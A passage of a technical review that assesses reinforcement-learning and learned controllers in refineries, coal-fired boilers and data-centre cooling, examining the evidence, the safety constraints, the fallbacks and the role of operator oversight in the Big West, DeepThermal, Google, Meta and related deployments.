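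A second controller works on diesel. Diesel must have a flash point, the temperature at which its vapour can ignite, above a legal or commercial minimum. Big West had been running 5 to 10°F above that minimum because its measurements were uncertain, and it cut that margin by about 4 to 5°F. The article gives no baseline period or method of comparison for either result.

The saving in diesel comes from reducing the buffer against error. An inferential that read the flash point 5°F too high mattered little when the buffer was 10°F, but with a 5°F buffer the same error puts the product at the limit. The laboratory can catch the error, but only a few hours later.

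*Closed-loop control on a refinery debutanizer, FCC riser and diesel stripper*, an Imubit case study by Buenemann, describes an unnamed American refinery with the same undersized debutaniser and diesel buffer. It is very probably Big West, so the case study doesn't count as a second success. Buenemann is unusually frank about a third controller, which adjusts the cracker's reaction temperature to maximise the value of the products. The improvement from this controller slowed after changes at the crude-oil column altered the cracker's feed, and the team had to retrain the model on data from the new feed.

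That controller also has to account for interactions between units, because a hotter reaction sends more material to the debutaniser. Imubit therefore included the downstream equipment's limits in the cracker controller's calculation. Tan's article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) presents coordination of RL agents across a whole site as a future direction. Tan writes that the system "continuously learns", but later explains that engineers retrain the models periodically, so operators should see the same policy from one shift to the next.

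### Whose limits, and what the off switch leaves running

At the refineries, the learned controller writes targets rather than valve positions. Buenemann says it sends them to the existing APC or DCS minute by minute, within limits set by plant engineers. According to Imubit's *Deep Learning Process control*, operators can narrow the range further while the controller runs, and Legrande and McCloud confirm that Big West's operators learned to set constraints and targets during commissioning. An operator who dislikes where a temperature is heading can therefore tighten its range and watch the result, without having to accept the trend or switch the controller off.

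Operators can also switch the controller off, which is why PTQ describes operations staff as the people whose trust matters most. The APC programs and PID loops underneath should then keep holding their targets, which makes this a much gentler fallback than manual control of two valves. It is unclear from the public accounts whether the targets stay at the controller's last values or return to the operators' earlier ones. On a debutaniser, the last values may keep the column close to flooding, so an operator who stops the controller because the feed has changed may still have to move the targets quickly.

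Much of the remaining evidence comes only from the vendor. Imubit, citing an October 2026 presentation by MOL's Omar Péter Hamadi, reports that MOL Group, a Central European oil company, runs the controller on its catalytic cracker alongside existing APC and within limits set by MOL's engineers. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024) names Marathon Petroleum, HF Sinclair and Citgo among the companies that have described their use of the product. Imubit's *Closed-Loop Physical AI for refining and gas processing* reports more than 100 closed-loop controllers worldwide and a 2% to 3% gain in jet fuel recovery "on top of existing APC" at one refinery. The jet fuel figure compares a learned controller with a working APC layer, a comparison missing from Yokkaichi, but Imubit gives neither the refinery's name nor the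 method, so outsiders cannot check it.

Imubit also states that the SIS keeps final authority, and that logic using the same limits as the SIS rejects any move that risks violating one. Engineers build an SIS to have final authority, and it does so provided that the learned controller cannot change it. Whether the logic rejects every risky move depends on how far ahead it predicts and whether it has its own sensors.

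Imubit says the controller keeps variables away from their trip points, yet the refineries bought it to run closer to their constraints. Both can be true, because operating constraints normally lie well inside the trip settings, and a steadier process can run with a smaller margin from its constraints. The operator still has less time to react when a disturbance absent from the model's training data pushes the unit over a constraint.

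Big West also uses the models to train its operators, who practise on offline copies of the controllers by responding to simulated feed changes, loss of cooling and shortages of reflux, the liquid returned to the top of a column. New operators previously learned by shadowing whoever was on shift. The practice should help operators keep the skills they need when they switch a controller off, although a simulator fitted to past records simulates severe upsets poorly.

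## Coal-fired boilers: recommendations carried out by operators

DeepThermal's policy recommends positions for dozens of fans, valves and air dampers in coal-fired power stations, and operators decide which recommendations to enter. A team at JD Technology, part of the Chinese online retailer JD, installed the system at four power stations in China: CHN Energy's Nanning and Langfang stations, Shanxi Xingneng, and Huadian Xinzhou Guangyu. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2021) described the method in *DeepThermal* and reported field tests of an hour or two each. Nearly all the public evidence comes from these tests.

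### Burning coal with the right amount of air

A coal-fired station grinds coal to powder and blows it into a furnace, where more air enters through 20 to 48 injection points. The valves at these points have to direct the air so that the burning coal forms one large fireball in the middle of the furnace. The heat turns water into steam for the turbine. Fans keep the furnace slightly below atmospheric pressure so that hot gas and ash don't blow out into the building.

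The main compromise concerns air. With too little, some carbon leaves the furnace unburned in the ash. Any excess carries heat up the chimney. Boiler efficiency is what remains after these losses:

$$\eta = 100\% - L_{gas} - L_{carbon} - L_{other}.$$

Extra oxygen also tends to produce more nitrogen oxides (NOx), which are pollutants. The best settings change with the load, the coal and the condition of the equipment, and 70 to 100 continuous control variables affect the result. Zhan and colleagues argue that PID and MPC can't handle a problem of this size, so earlier optimisers handled parts of the boiler separately and operators relied on experience for the rest.

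Modern units already reach 90% to 94% efficiency, which leaves little room for improvement. The team estimates that even a 0.5% gain would save a 600-megawatt unit more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year.

### Learning from the plant's records

The team considered an accurate physical simulator of the boiler impossible, partly because some areas are too hot for sensors. It therefore used offline RL, with one or two years of data from each plant. At one record every 20 to 30 seconds, this came to one to two million records. The team left out older data because equipment behaves differently as it wears. Engineers condensed more than 800 sensors and about 100 control variables into 100 to 170 numbers for the state and 30 to 50 for the action.

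The team trained a simulator on these records, using a neural network with a memory of recent steps. It has three linked blocks, for grinding, burning and steam, in the order of the real process. During training, the network took 20 steps as input and predicted the next 10, which span about three to five minutes. The efficiency gains in the field took about an hour to develop, so the policy's estimate of them depends on the Bellman equation to link many short predictions.

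The published accuracy figures for the simulator can't be right as labelled. A root-mean-square error is never smaller than the mean absolute error of the same predictions, but the reported value is smaller for four of the five models compared, including the team's own. The team may have forgotten to take the square root.

The learning algorithm, called MORE, runs two checks on simulated experience before using it. The first adds small random changes to the simulator's input. If the predictions then scatter widely, MORE discards that piece of experience. For the second check, another neural network estimates a density $p$, which measures how well the records cover this combination of state and action. If $p$ is below a threshold $l_p$, MORE keeps the experience but reduces its reward:

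$$\hat r \leftarrow \frac{\hat r}{1 + \kappa\,(l_p - p)}.$$

With $\kappa = 5$, the value the team used in its benchmark tests, a shortfall of 0.2 halves the reward. The policy can still go slightly beyond what operators have done, which is necessary to outperform them.

Neither check can show that a prediction is correct. Suppose operators usually add air when they see a poor flame. If no sensor records the flame, extra air will coincide with poor combustion in the data, and the simulator may learn that air causes the problem. That prediction could pass both checks, because extra air and poor combustion often occur together in the records and the prediction may be stable.

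### A safety limit on an average

The reward gives efficiency a weight of 0.8 and NOx reduction a weight of 0.2. Safety enters through separate costs, which the policy incurs when the load, the furnace pressure or a temperature breaks its limit. Experts chose weights to combine them into a single cost $\tilde c$, and training looks for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\tilde c_t\right] \le l.$$

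To enforce this, MORE maximises $Q_r - \lambda\,(Q_c - l)$, where $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are its estimates of future reward and future cost. During training, the algorithm raises $\lambda$ whenever the estimated cost is above $l$, so engineers do not have to guess a fixed penalty.

The limit still applies to an average. Suppose the cost is 1 for every 30 seconds that the furnace is above atmospheric pressure, with $\gamma = 0.99$ and $l = 0.5$. One run in 100 begins with 20 minutes of excess pressure, and the others have none. That run has a discounted cost of about 33, so the average is 0.33. The policy meets the limit even though hot gas could have been escaping for 20 minutes. Discounting also gives later violations less weight, so one that comes two and a half hours into a run counts about a twentieth as much as an immediate one. And because the costs are added together, fewer temperature violations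 can offset more pressure violations.

In addition, MORE estimates much of this average in the simulator, where its estimates are more conservative for rewards than for costs. It takes the lower of two estimates of future reward and reduces rewards in poorly covered regions, but it uses a single estimate for costs and does not raise them in those regions. The records probably also contain few violations for the simulator to learn from.

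The team tested the constraint on a simulated running robot, and total cost stayed below all three limits they tried. Zhan's 2021 preprint of *DeepThermal* still lists strict constraint satisfaction and robustness to sensor errors as open problems.

Zhan later helped to develop an alternative. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*, call constraints on averages "unacceptable to safety-critical industrial application". Their method, FISOR, replaces the sum of costs with the worst moment:

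$$V_h^*(s) = \min_\pi \max_t\, h(s_t),$$

where $h$ is positive when a limit is broken. If $V_h^*(s)$ is zero or less, some policy can start from state $s$ and never break the limit. One bad step can't disappear into an average of good ones.

On 26 simulated tasks, FISOR was the only method that stayed within the permitted level of safety violations every time. A method that used a self-adjusting penalty like DeepThermal's, but without a simulator, averaged roughly 7 to 11 times the permitted level across the three groups of tasks. FISOR still often had some violations, because it has to estimate $V_h^*$ from limited data. It aims to respect the limit at every moment but does not guarantee this, and Zheng and colleagues did not test it on a plant.

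### From the screen to the boiler

In the control room, DeepThermal shows the current setting of each control variable above the recommended one. Red marks a large difference between the two, and yellow marks a medium one. The team matched the layout to each station's DCS screens so that operators could find the corresponding control quickly. Operators type in information that no sensor supplies, such as the chemical properties of the coal.

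The policy works from live sensor data, but Zhan and colleagues don't report how often the recommendations change or how often operators acted on them. If the screen refreshed at the same rate as the training data, 30 to 50 values would change every 20 to 30 seconds, far too many to enter by hand. Operators would have had to choose which values to enter, presumably starting with those shown in red.

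The policy calculates all its actions as a set. For example, it might recommend more air at the top of the furnace and less at the bottom, which keeps total airflow constant. If an operator makes only the first change, total airflow increases and the boiler runs at a combination of settings that the policy never recommended.

A red value also does not show whether the recommendation is sound. The policy may differ sharply from the operator because it has found an improvement, or because conditions are unlike anything in its records. MORE's density check could help tell these cases apart, but the team does not describe any on-screen warning of unfamiliar conditions. The ENEOS and Preferred Networks system in Japan was required to have one.

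Engineers can retrain the policy every few months on new records, which helps it keep up with wear. These records show only what happened after changes that operators made, so retraining may not correct a bad recommendation that operators keep refusing.

### Six tests in about eight hours

The team published results from two of the four stations. In each test, operators adjusted the boiler according to the recommendations while the unit ran at a set load.

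| Station and load | Length of test | Largest rise in efficiency (percentage points) | Other reported changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning, 270 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.52 | NOx roughly stable |
| Nanning, 290 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.31 | NOx roughly stable |
| Nanning, 310 MW | 1 to 1.5 hours | 0.48 | NOx roughly stable |
| Langfang, 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 | NOx roughly stable; exhaust gas up to 9.8°C cooler |
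| Langfang, 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 | NOx down from 128 to 119 mg per cubic metre; exhaust gas 8.6°C cooler |
| Langfang, 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 | Carbon in fly ash down from 0.56% to 0.38% |

The baseline was the boiler's efficiency at the start of the same test. Nobody ran a comparison in which operators spent an hour trying to improve combustion without the recommendations, so some of the gain may have come from operators giving the boiler more attention than usual.

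Reporting the largest rise also exaggerates the effect. If efficiency readings varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the highest of 20 independent readings would be about 0.19 points above a typical starting value even if nothing had improved. An average over the last half-hour would have been a fairer measure.

Zhan and colleagues cite falls in exhaust temperature, exhaust oxygen and fly-ash carbon as clear evidence of better combustion. But power stations commonly calculate boiler efficiency from these same quantities. If Nanning and Langfang did so, the falls account for the rise in efficiency but don't independently confirm it. In the 200-megawatt test, each kilogram of coal would have produced about 12 kilograms of exhaust gas. Cooling that gas by 8.6°C keeps roughly 100 kilojoules in the boiler, or 0.4% of the energy in the coal, which is most of the reported efficiency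 gain of 0.65 percentage points. Soot blowing, a routine cleaning of the boiler tubes with steam jets, also lowers the exhaust temperature, and the team doesn't mention whether any took place.

Still, efficiency rose in all six tests, at different loads and at two stations, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The tests support the claim that operators using DeepThermal could improve a boiler's efficiency by a few tenths of a percentage point within an hour. They don't show savings over a year or performance while the load is changing. Zhan and colleagues say the system operated safely at all four stations and passed acceptance checks by industry experts, but they give no long-term figures. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024) presents DeepThermal as a real-world use of safe RL and repeats the Nanning results, but adds no new measurements.

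### What the operators contributed

The tests measured the operators and the policy together. Suppose nine recommendations in ten would raise efficiency by 0.1 points and the tenth would lower it by 2. If an operator rejects every bad recommendation and follows the rest, the average gain is 0.09 points per recommendation. Under direct control, the same policy would lose 0.11 points on average. The policy would look useful in an advisory trial, but it would be useful only with an operator screening its recommendations.

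Cautious operators may also make the policy look worse than it is by rejecting good advice or entering it too late to help. Readers can't tell the direction of the bias without a log of each recommendation, what the operator did and why. Zhan and colleagues published no acceptance rate.

Even a complete log has a gap. Bloor and colleagues recommend off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new policy would perform from data that another controller produced. In its simplest form, for single decisions, the estimate is

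$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\pi(a_i|s_i)}{\mu(a_i|s_i)}\,r_i,$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the new policy would choose action $a_i$, and $\mu$ is the probability that the operators would. Actions that the policy favours and operators seldom take get a large weight. If operators always refuse a certain kind of move, $\mu$ is zero, the data contain no examples of it, and no weighting can recover its effect. These are the moves that an owner would most need to know about before removing the operator.

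Lademann and colleagues tested a policy without this filter on a factory's energy system, comparing it with the existing rules for 90 days in simulation and 3 days on the real system. In simulation, the policy cut the operating cost from 8.8 to 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. On the real system, the policy's operating cost was 8.6 cents and its temperature error was 3.5°C, compared with 8.3 cents and 1.1°C for the rules. Three days is a short test, and demand may have differed between the two runs. But an operator who saw the temperature drifting would probably have overruled the policy, so an advisory trial would have shown a better result.

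### Later systems that write to the boiler

Accounts published since 2025 describe coal-fired plants where software changes settings without an operator approving each change. The clearest examples combine learned predictions with conventional optimisation or control rather than with reinforcement learning.

*Enhancing Efficiency in Coal-Fired Boilers Using a New Predictive Control Method* (2026), from a group led by Zhejiang University, describes a 24-hour test on a boiler that produces 300 tonnes of steam an hour. A neural network predicts exhaust oxygen, the pressure in the bed of burning coal, and steam temperature. An optimiser then adjusts a fan, an ash discharger and a cooling-water valve through the DCS, within minimum, maximum and rate-of-change limits. Fluctuations in the three predicted quantities were 62%, 51% and 40% smaller than under the original control. The paper extrapolates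 its estimated annual gain of 1.77% from that one day.

At the 600-megawatt Dingzhou unit, a neural network predicts steam temperature and a form of MPC controls it, while separate decision logic starts and stops the coal mills. Liu, Du and colleagues (2025), who worked on the project, report in *Critical Review of Intelligent Coal-Fired Power Technologies and Applications* that daily manual operations fell by more than 98% for steam temperature and 96% for the mills. With so few manual operations left, operators can no longer be filtering individual decisions, so these results are better evidence of how the software performs than DeepThermal's are.

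Other methods can produce gains about as large as DeepThermal's. *关于拟提名2025年度天津市科学技术奖项目的公示* (2025), an award notice from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, credits a combustion-control project at CHN Energy's Binhai plant in Tianjin with raising boiler efficiency by at least 0.5%. The notice describes fast furnace-temperature sensing and predictive control but doesn't mention RL.

*A synergetic control framework for pulverizing systems of coal-fired power plants* (2026) combines RL with an established type of MPC to control coal mills. But there appears to be no published case of an RL policy directly controlling a full-scale coal-fired boiler.

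Policies trained on plant records have controlled equipment directly in settings where mistakes do less harm. Bloor and colleagues describe one that controls acidity in open photobioreactors, which grow microorganisms using light. It first learned from the records of a PID controller, then trained a little more each day on the real system. Zhan later applied offline RL to data-centre cooling, and *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports closed-loop control of the cooling units in a working data centre.

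## Data-centre cooling, from advice to direct control

Google's data centres, like the DeepThermal power stations, began with a program in advisory mode. In August 2018 Google and DeepMind, an AI laboratory with the same parent company, announced that the program now controlled the cooling directly. They listed eight safety mechanisms, a fuller account than is available for Yokkaichi or Fadhili. The controller was probably not RL in the usual sense, but later projects at Meta and in China did use trained policies.

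Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Fans blow cold air past them, air-handling units pass the heat from the air to water, and chillers and cooling towers cool the water again. If the cooling falls short, servers slow down or suffer damage, which is expensive but far less dangerous than a leak of hydrogen sulphide. Engineers commonly measure efficiency by power usage effectiveness,

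$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{energy used by the whole building}}{\text{energy used by the computing equipment}},$$

which would be 1 if cooling and electrical losses took no energy at all.

### Why the operators asked for direct control

Evans and Gao (2016) describe the recommendation system in *DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%*. Engineers trained a group of neural networks on records from thousands of sensors to predict future PUE. Two more groups predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the program could check whether a recommendation would break an operating constraint.

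In tests at a live data centre, the system cut the energy used for cooling by 40%. This reduced the "PUE overhead", the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, the same reduction would lower PUE to about 1.10 and save 1.6% of the building's energy. The published graph shows PUE dropping when engineers switched the recommendations on and rising when they switched them off. Comparing the same site on the same day avoids many of the doubts about the steam savings at Yokkaichi, but the graph covers only one day.

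The operators learned from the recommendations, for example, to spread the cooling load over more equipment. This can save a lot of energy because a fan's power rises roughly with the cube of its speed, so two fans at half speed move about as much air as one at full speed, for a quarter of the power. But Gamble and Gao (2018) explain in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that carrying out the advice took too much effort and supervision, and that the operators wanted to know whether they could get similar savings without entering the settings by hand. At the later system's pace of one decision every five minutes, they would have had 288 sets of settings to review each day.

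### One five-minute cycle

Under direct control, the program ran in Google's cloud, away from the data centre, and each cycle had five steps:

1. The program takes a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use and temperature.
3. The program discards actions whose effects it is unsure about and actions that break a list of safety constraints written by the operators.
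4. It picks the remaining action with the lowest predicted energy use and sends it to the data centre.
5. The local control system checks the action against its own constraints and then carries it out.

An invented example shows how the two checks differ. The program tests whether it can save energy at the chiller by warming the chilled water from 10 to 13°C. The networks predict that the air reaching the servers would rise to 27.5°C, above the limit of 27°C, so the program rejects that setting. At 12°C the predicted air temperature is 26.4°C, so the program sends that setting to the local system. The local system allows chilled water no warmer than 11.5°C and rejects the instruction. The published account doesn't cover what happens after that, such as whether the last accepted setting stays in force.

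There are billions of possible actions. Ten machines with eight settings each would already give $8^{10}$, or about 1.07 billion, combinations. Gamble and Gao don't explain how the program searches them.

### The eight safety mechanisms

Google and DeepMind explained some of the mechanisms at length and gave others a single line.

1. Uncertainty estimation: the program calculates its confidence in each action and drops those with low confidence. One common method is to compare several networks. If five of them predict air temperatures between 22 and 23°C, they agree, whereas predictions from 20 to 28°C suggest that the action is unfamiliar.
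2. Two-layer verification: the cloud program and the local control system each check an action before it takes effect.
3. Constant communication between the cloud program and the site: without it, the site could be running on an old instruction while conditions changed.
4. Continuous monitoring for violations of the safety constraints: this applies to the state of the cooling system after an action, so it can reveal a mistake that both earlier checks missed.
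5. Automatic failover to a "neutral state" if the AI does violate a constraint: nobody has to notice the problem first.
6. Smooth transfer during a failover: a sudden jump from the AI's settings to very different ones could itself disturb the cooling.
7. Rules and heuristics as a backup: conventional automation on site runs the cooling when the AI is off.
8. Human override: operators can leave AI control at any time, and their commands take precedence over the AI's.

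The two layers of verification make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The cloud check predicts the effects of a setting, so it can reject a permitted water temperature that would overheat the servers an hour later. The local check doesn't depend on the cloud program, so it still works if that program malfunctions or the message arrives corrupted. It also gives the operators a boundary that the program can't move. But a setting within the local limits passes both checks if the networks wrongly predict that it is safe. A sensor stuck at a safe reading could also defeat both checks if both rely on it.

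Monitoring and failover are then the only remaining automatic protection. They respond after the AI has broken a constraint, so they protect the servers only if the constraint is set some way below the temperature at which damage begins. Google has not published these margins.

The automatic backup is much better than the manual one at Yokkaichi, because an operator who only suspects a problem can leave AI control with little downside beyond some extra energy use. Gamble and Gao report that the system was operating safely and dependably, but they don't say how often operators or the automatic failover ended AI control. With those counts, readers could tell how much of the safety record was due to the program and how much to the safeguards.

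### The rise from 12% to 30%

Google reported an efficiency gain of about 12% when direct control began and about 30% nine months later, compared with historical performance before AI control. It measured efficiency in kilowatts of electricity per ton of cooling, where a ton means removing heat at about 3.5 kilowatts. A plant that had needed 0.60 kilowatts per ton would need 0.42 after a 30% improvement. The figures date from 2017 and 2018 and don't show what the system saves today. Electronics Cooling's *DCIM and DeepMind Take 2* (2018) noted that much of Google's data remained unpublished.

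Gamble and Gao attribute the rise to more training data, which grew from about 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Their averaging could also have produced some of it. Their graph shows a trailing twelve-month average that starts in September 2017. If the average included only months under direct control, its first points covered warm weather and its last ones also covered a winter, when cooling takes less energy. If it reached back before the launch, the early points included months without direct control. In either case, the curve could have risen without any improvement in the controller, unless Google corrected for the weather, and the announcement doesn't mention a correction.

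The AI still probably did some real learning. Dan Fuenffinger, a Google operator, was impressed that it had learned to use winter conditions to produce colder water than normal.

The 30% figure and the 40% figure from 2016 use different measures and baselines, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of removing the operators. Google deliberately limited the direct controller to a narrower range than it might have used, accepting smaller savings for the sake of safety. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured, but the early safety record would be weaker evidence about a controller with wider limits.

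### Reinforcement learning, or prediction and search?

Neither of Google's announcements calls the system reinforcement learning or describes a trained policy. In 2016 the networks learned from records to predict PUE from settings, which is ordinary supervised learning. In 2018 the program searched for the action with the best predicted result, much as an MPC program does with its model. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's system as confirmed RL without a primary source showing an RL controller, but it does count a later field trial with the building company Trane.

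On the published evidence, Google's system used prediction plus search and was retrained on the results of its own operation. This is similar to Q-learning, because a network that predicts a site's energy use after an action estimates something close to $Q(s,a)$, and a Q-learning policy also chooses the action with the best estimate. However, $Q^*$ is the value of an action when every later decision is optimal, whereas a network trained on records predicts what usually followed under whichever controller was running. The system is therefore weak evidence about how trained policies perform. The eight mechanisms are still relevant because most of them would work the same way whatever method chose the action.

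*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Boutilier and colleagues, 2018) presents a second Google system as an application of RL, although the controller uses MPC. It managed the fans and water valves of dozens of air-handling units on a server floor, while DeepMind's system worked on the plant that supplies cooled water to such units.

This controller did learn by trial and error on live equipment, within strict limits. For about three hours each fan and valve took a random walk:

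$$u_{t+1} = \max\big(u_{min},\ \min(u_{max},\ u_t + v_t)\big),$$

where $u$ is the fan speed or valve opening and $v_t$ is a random change no larger than a set maximum $\Delta$. The engineers took the range from $u_{min}$ to $u_{max}$ from past operation and kept both limits in force once the controller took over. From the random moves the program fitted a simple linear model, which it then used to plan a new set of moves every 30 seconds.

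Three hours of these small experiments produced a better model than a week of ordinary records, because the old PID controllers had hardly varied their settings. Big West's refinery records had the same weakness. In a one-day test, the new controller's combined score for fan power and water use was 18% lower overall than PID's over a week, though PID did better when the water was cool and the servers were lightly loaded. Lazic and colleagues estimated that the controller cut server-floor cooling costs by about 9% when it also ran slightly warmer. Temperatures stayed near their targets most of the time, but the team published no count of violations and described no fallback.

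### A trained policy in a Chinese data centre

*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the most detailed public account of an RL policy controlling a working data centre. Zhan, who led the DeepThermal work, and his colleagues tested the policy during 2024 in two server rooms that ran the workload of a large Chinese video site. The policy set the fan speed and water-valve opening of each cooling unit. Global Data Solutions helped fund the work and employed four of the researchers.

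The team had 15 to 20 months of records for each room and no simulator. As at Google, the records covered a narrow range of settings, so the researchers built some knowledge of the room into the learning. One network represented which sensors were near which cooling units. The team also trained a pair of models, one predicting each change forwards in time and the other backwards, and penalised them when the backward step failed to undo the forward one. This penalty discouraged the models from learning accidental patterns, even though heat doesn't flow backwards. The team then trained the policy to maximise estimated reward while staying close to the recorded actions.

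Safety entered through the reward. For each sensor in the cold aisles, where the servers draw in air, training subtracted a weighted penalty of

$$\ln\left(1 + e^{\,T-25}\right),$$

where $T$ is the temperature in degrees Celsius and 25°C is the limit. The penalty is 0.05 at 22°C, 0.69 at 25°C and 1.31 at 26°C. It therefore starts to discourage the policy before the limit, but there is no sharp jump at the limit itself. The team acknowledges that penalties of this kind may not be enough to ensure safety in some special conditions.

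After the policy was checked against recorded data and its output was inspected, the data-centre operator let it control four cooling units in each room, then six, then all ten or eleven. The results below give the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use.

| Period in 2024 | Units under the policy | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–6 May | None (PID control) | 4.32–4.42% | 6.03–6.04% |
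| 7–9 May | 4 | 3.62–3.68% | 5.16–5.19% |
| 23–29 September | 6 | 3.63% | 5.06% |
| 30 October to 1 November (B), 11–12 November (A) | All | 3.40% | 4.85% |

The team reports savings of 14% to 21%. The May results, which show savings of 14% to 18%, are the most convincing because the two controllers ran within days of each other under similar server loads. The higher figures compare autumn with May, so a change in season could account for part of them. In a longer test in Room B, the policy ran four units for two weeks and PID ran them for the next two. The policy used less energy at every level of server load.

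The percentages cover only the cooling units in the rooms, not the chillers. With the policy controlling every unit in Room B, the saving was about 7 kilowatts, or 1.2% of the servers' power use. The policy tended to slow the fans and open the water valves slightly, which could have shifted some of the cooling load to the chillers. The team found no noticeable change in the chilled-water pumps or the water temperature when the policy took over, but it didn't report the chillers' power use.

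No cold-aisle temperature exceeded the 25°C limit in more than 2,000 hours. If violations occurred at random, that record would rule out, with 95% confidence, a rate above about one every 28 days. But in many tests the policy controlled only some of the units, while the others stayed under PID control and could compensate for its mistakes. The periods in the table when the policy controlled every unit total only 79 hours.

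The researchers also tested several controllers on a small rig of 22 servers, with a stricter limit of 22°C, for six hours at each of three loads. Their own policy stayed within the limit, but conservative Q-learning, another offline method, did not. Other policies trained offline could therefore exceed the temperature limit in a data centre, even though this one did not.

The system sent commands directly to the cooling units every five minutes. The paper doesn't mention a hard limit on those commands, a second check or an automatic fallback. It does describe smoothing the commands by averaging the policy's latest five outputs. This avoids sudden changes, but if the policy's output for a fan went from 40% to 90% and stayed there, the command would rise to 50% at once and reach 90% only 20 minutes later. This delay would hinder the response to an emergency, so a safe design would need a way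 to bypass the smoothing.

### Meta's simulator-trained controller

Meta trained its policy in a simulator because a miscalculation during experiments on a live data centre could cause problems such as a loss of power (Meta, 2022). The simulator uses physical equations to calculate how a building will respond to weather, server load and settings, so the policy can be trained in conditions that the site has never experienced.

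Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a training process that starts from a real past observation, tries various actions in the simulator and keeps those with the best reward. The policy then learns to choose similar actions in similar situations. Google's program searched for a good action during every cycle of operation, whereas Meta's system searched only during training, and just the finished policy runs at the site.

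The data centres draw in outside air and add moisture when that air is too hot or dry. Since a pilot began in 2021, the policy has set only the supply fans' airflow setpoint. The building management system, the building's equivalent of a DCS, still controls temperature and humidity. Over the pilot's first few years, fan energy at one group of data centres fell by 20% on average and water use by 4%. If the fans follow the cube law, cutting airflow by only about 7% would save that much energy.

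Meta reports that temperatures "never went out of spec", though the permitted range was wide, from 18 to 30°C. The statement accompanies a sample graph, so it is unclear whether it covers the whole pilot. Meta published no minimum for the airflow setpoint and no fallback procedure. The building management system had its own method for calculating airflow, which could have replaced the policy if it stopped. By 2024 the company was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

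### Work from 2026

In 2026 some researchers moved the safety check into a continuously updated simulation of the site, called a digital twin. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, from Nanyang Technological University and Alibaba, keep a collection of trained policies and test each proposed action in the twin before using it. If the twin predicts a violation, the program replaces the action $a$ with the nearest one in the safe set:

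$$a_{safe} = \arg\min_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_{safe}} \lVert a' - a \rVert.$$

If a policy proposed a fan speed of 35% and the twin found no speed below 42% to be safe, the fan would run at 42%. An expert can then approve the action, change it or switch to a more cautious policy. The design responds to falling confidence in AI among data-centre staff. In an industry survey that Zhang and colleagues cite, the share who trusted AI to make operating decisions fell from 76% in 2022 to 58% in 2024.

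The best policy saved 4.09% of energy and kept the air entering the servers between 18 and 27°C throughout, but the researchers measured both results in the twin, not in the data centre it modelled. The twin's predictions of total cooling power were wrong by 1.86% on average, nearly half the saving, although some of that error would cancel out when comparing two controllers. The policies had also trained in the twin, so if one had learned to exploit a mistake in the simulation, the safety check would contain the same mistake and approve the action.

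Simulated savings can be much larger. *New software could cut cooling energy use by 25% in data centers* (Tkacik, 2026) describes a Penn State program that trains an agent in a virtual data centre. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) warns that simplified assumptions about server load inflate such results, and finds that the algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from real deployments.

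Equinix's *The Sustainability Stack* (2026) credits "adaptive AI controls", a label that could cover many techniques, with saving 900 megawatt-hours a year (about 100 kilowatts on average) at a Frankfurt data centre. NTT Data and Daikin planned to start their own trial in July, according to Telecompaper's *NTT Data, Daikin begin AI cooling optimisation trial for data centres*.

Phaidra, an American company, describes its controller as RL. According to Phaidra's *Built on operational expertise*, its founders include Jim Gao, who co-wrote both of Google's announcements. The controller manages liquid cooling for AI servers, whose power use can jump within seconds. Phaidra's *Breakthrough AI-driven liquid cooling management* describes how the controller reads the electrical power of the server racks and changes the setpoints of the units that pump coolant before the liquid warms up. This cuts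 the response delay from minutes to less than 10 seconds.

According to the event page for Singh and Levstik's *Semantic Blindness*, a talk by Phaidra staff, the company's main result is that its controller overshot the target temperature by 75% to 80% less than a well-tuned PID controller when server load rose suddenly. For example, if PID had let the coolant go 4°C too high, Phaidra's controller would have held the excess to 1°C or less. That would be a safety benefit, but it isn't clear from this figure whether either controller broke a temperature limit.

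As in the test on Yokogawa's water rig, some of RL's advantage in this comparison may also come from an extra measurement, the power readings. Engineers can add these readings to a conventional PID loop through feedforward control. Testing the policy against PID with feedforward would show how much of the improvement came from learning.

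## Chillers and commercial building products

After using a similar controller in Google's data centres, DeepMind and Google tried one in ordinary buildings with Trane, which makes cooling equipment and building controls. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes live trials at a plant that cools several buildings on a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. It covers the algorithm, the limits and a comparison with the existing controls, and is probably the fullest public account of a learned controller in a commercial building. Companies now sell AI control for thousands of buildings but publish far less about how it works.

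### How a chiller plant works

A chiller is a large refrigeration machine that cools water for a building's air handlers. The chilled water picks up heat from the building's air and carries it to the chiller, whose compressor moves the heat into a separate loop of condenser water. That water flows to outdoor cooling towers, where some of it evaporates and cools the rest. In cold weather, many plants can leave the compressor off and use only the towers for cooling, which engineers call free cooling.

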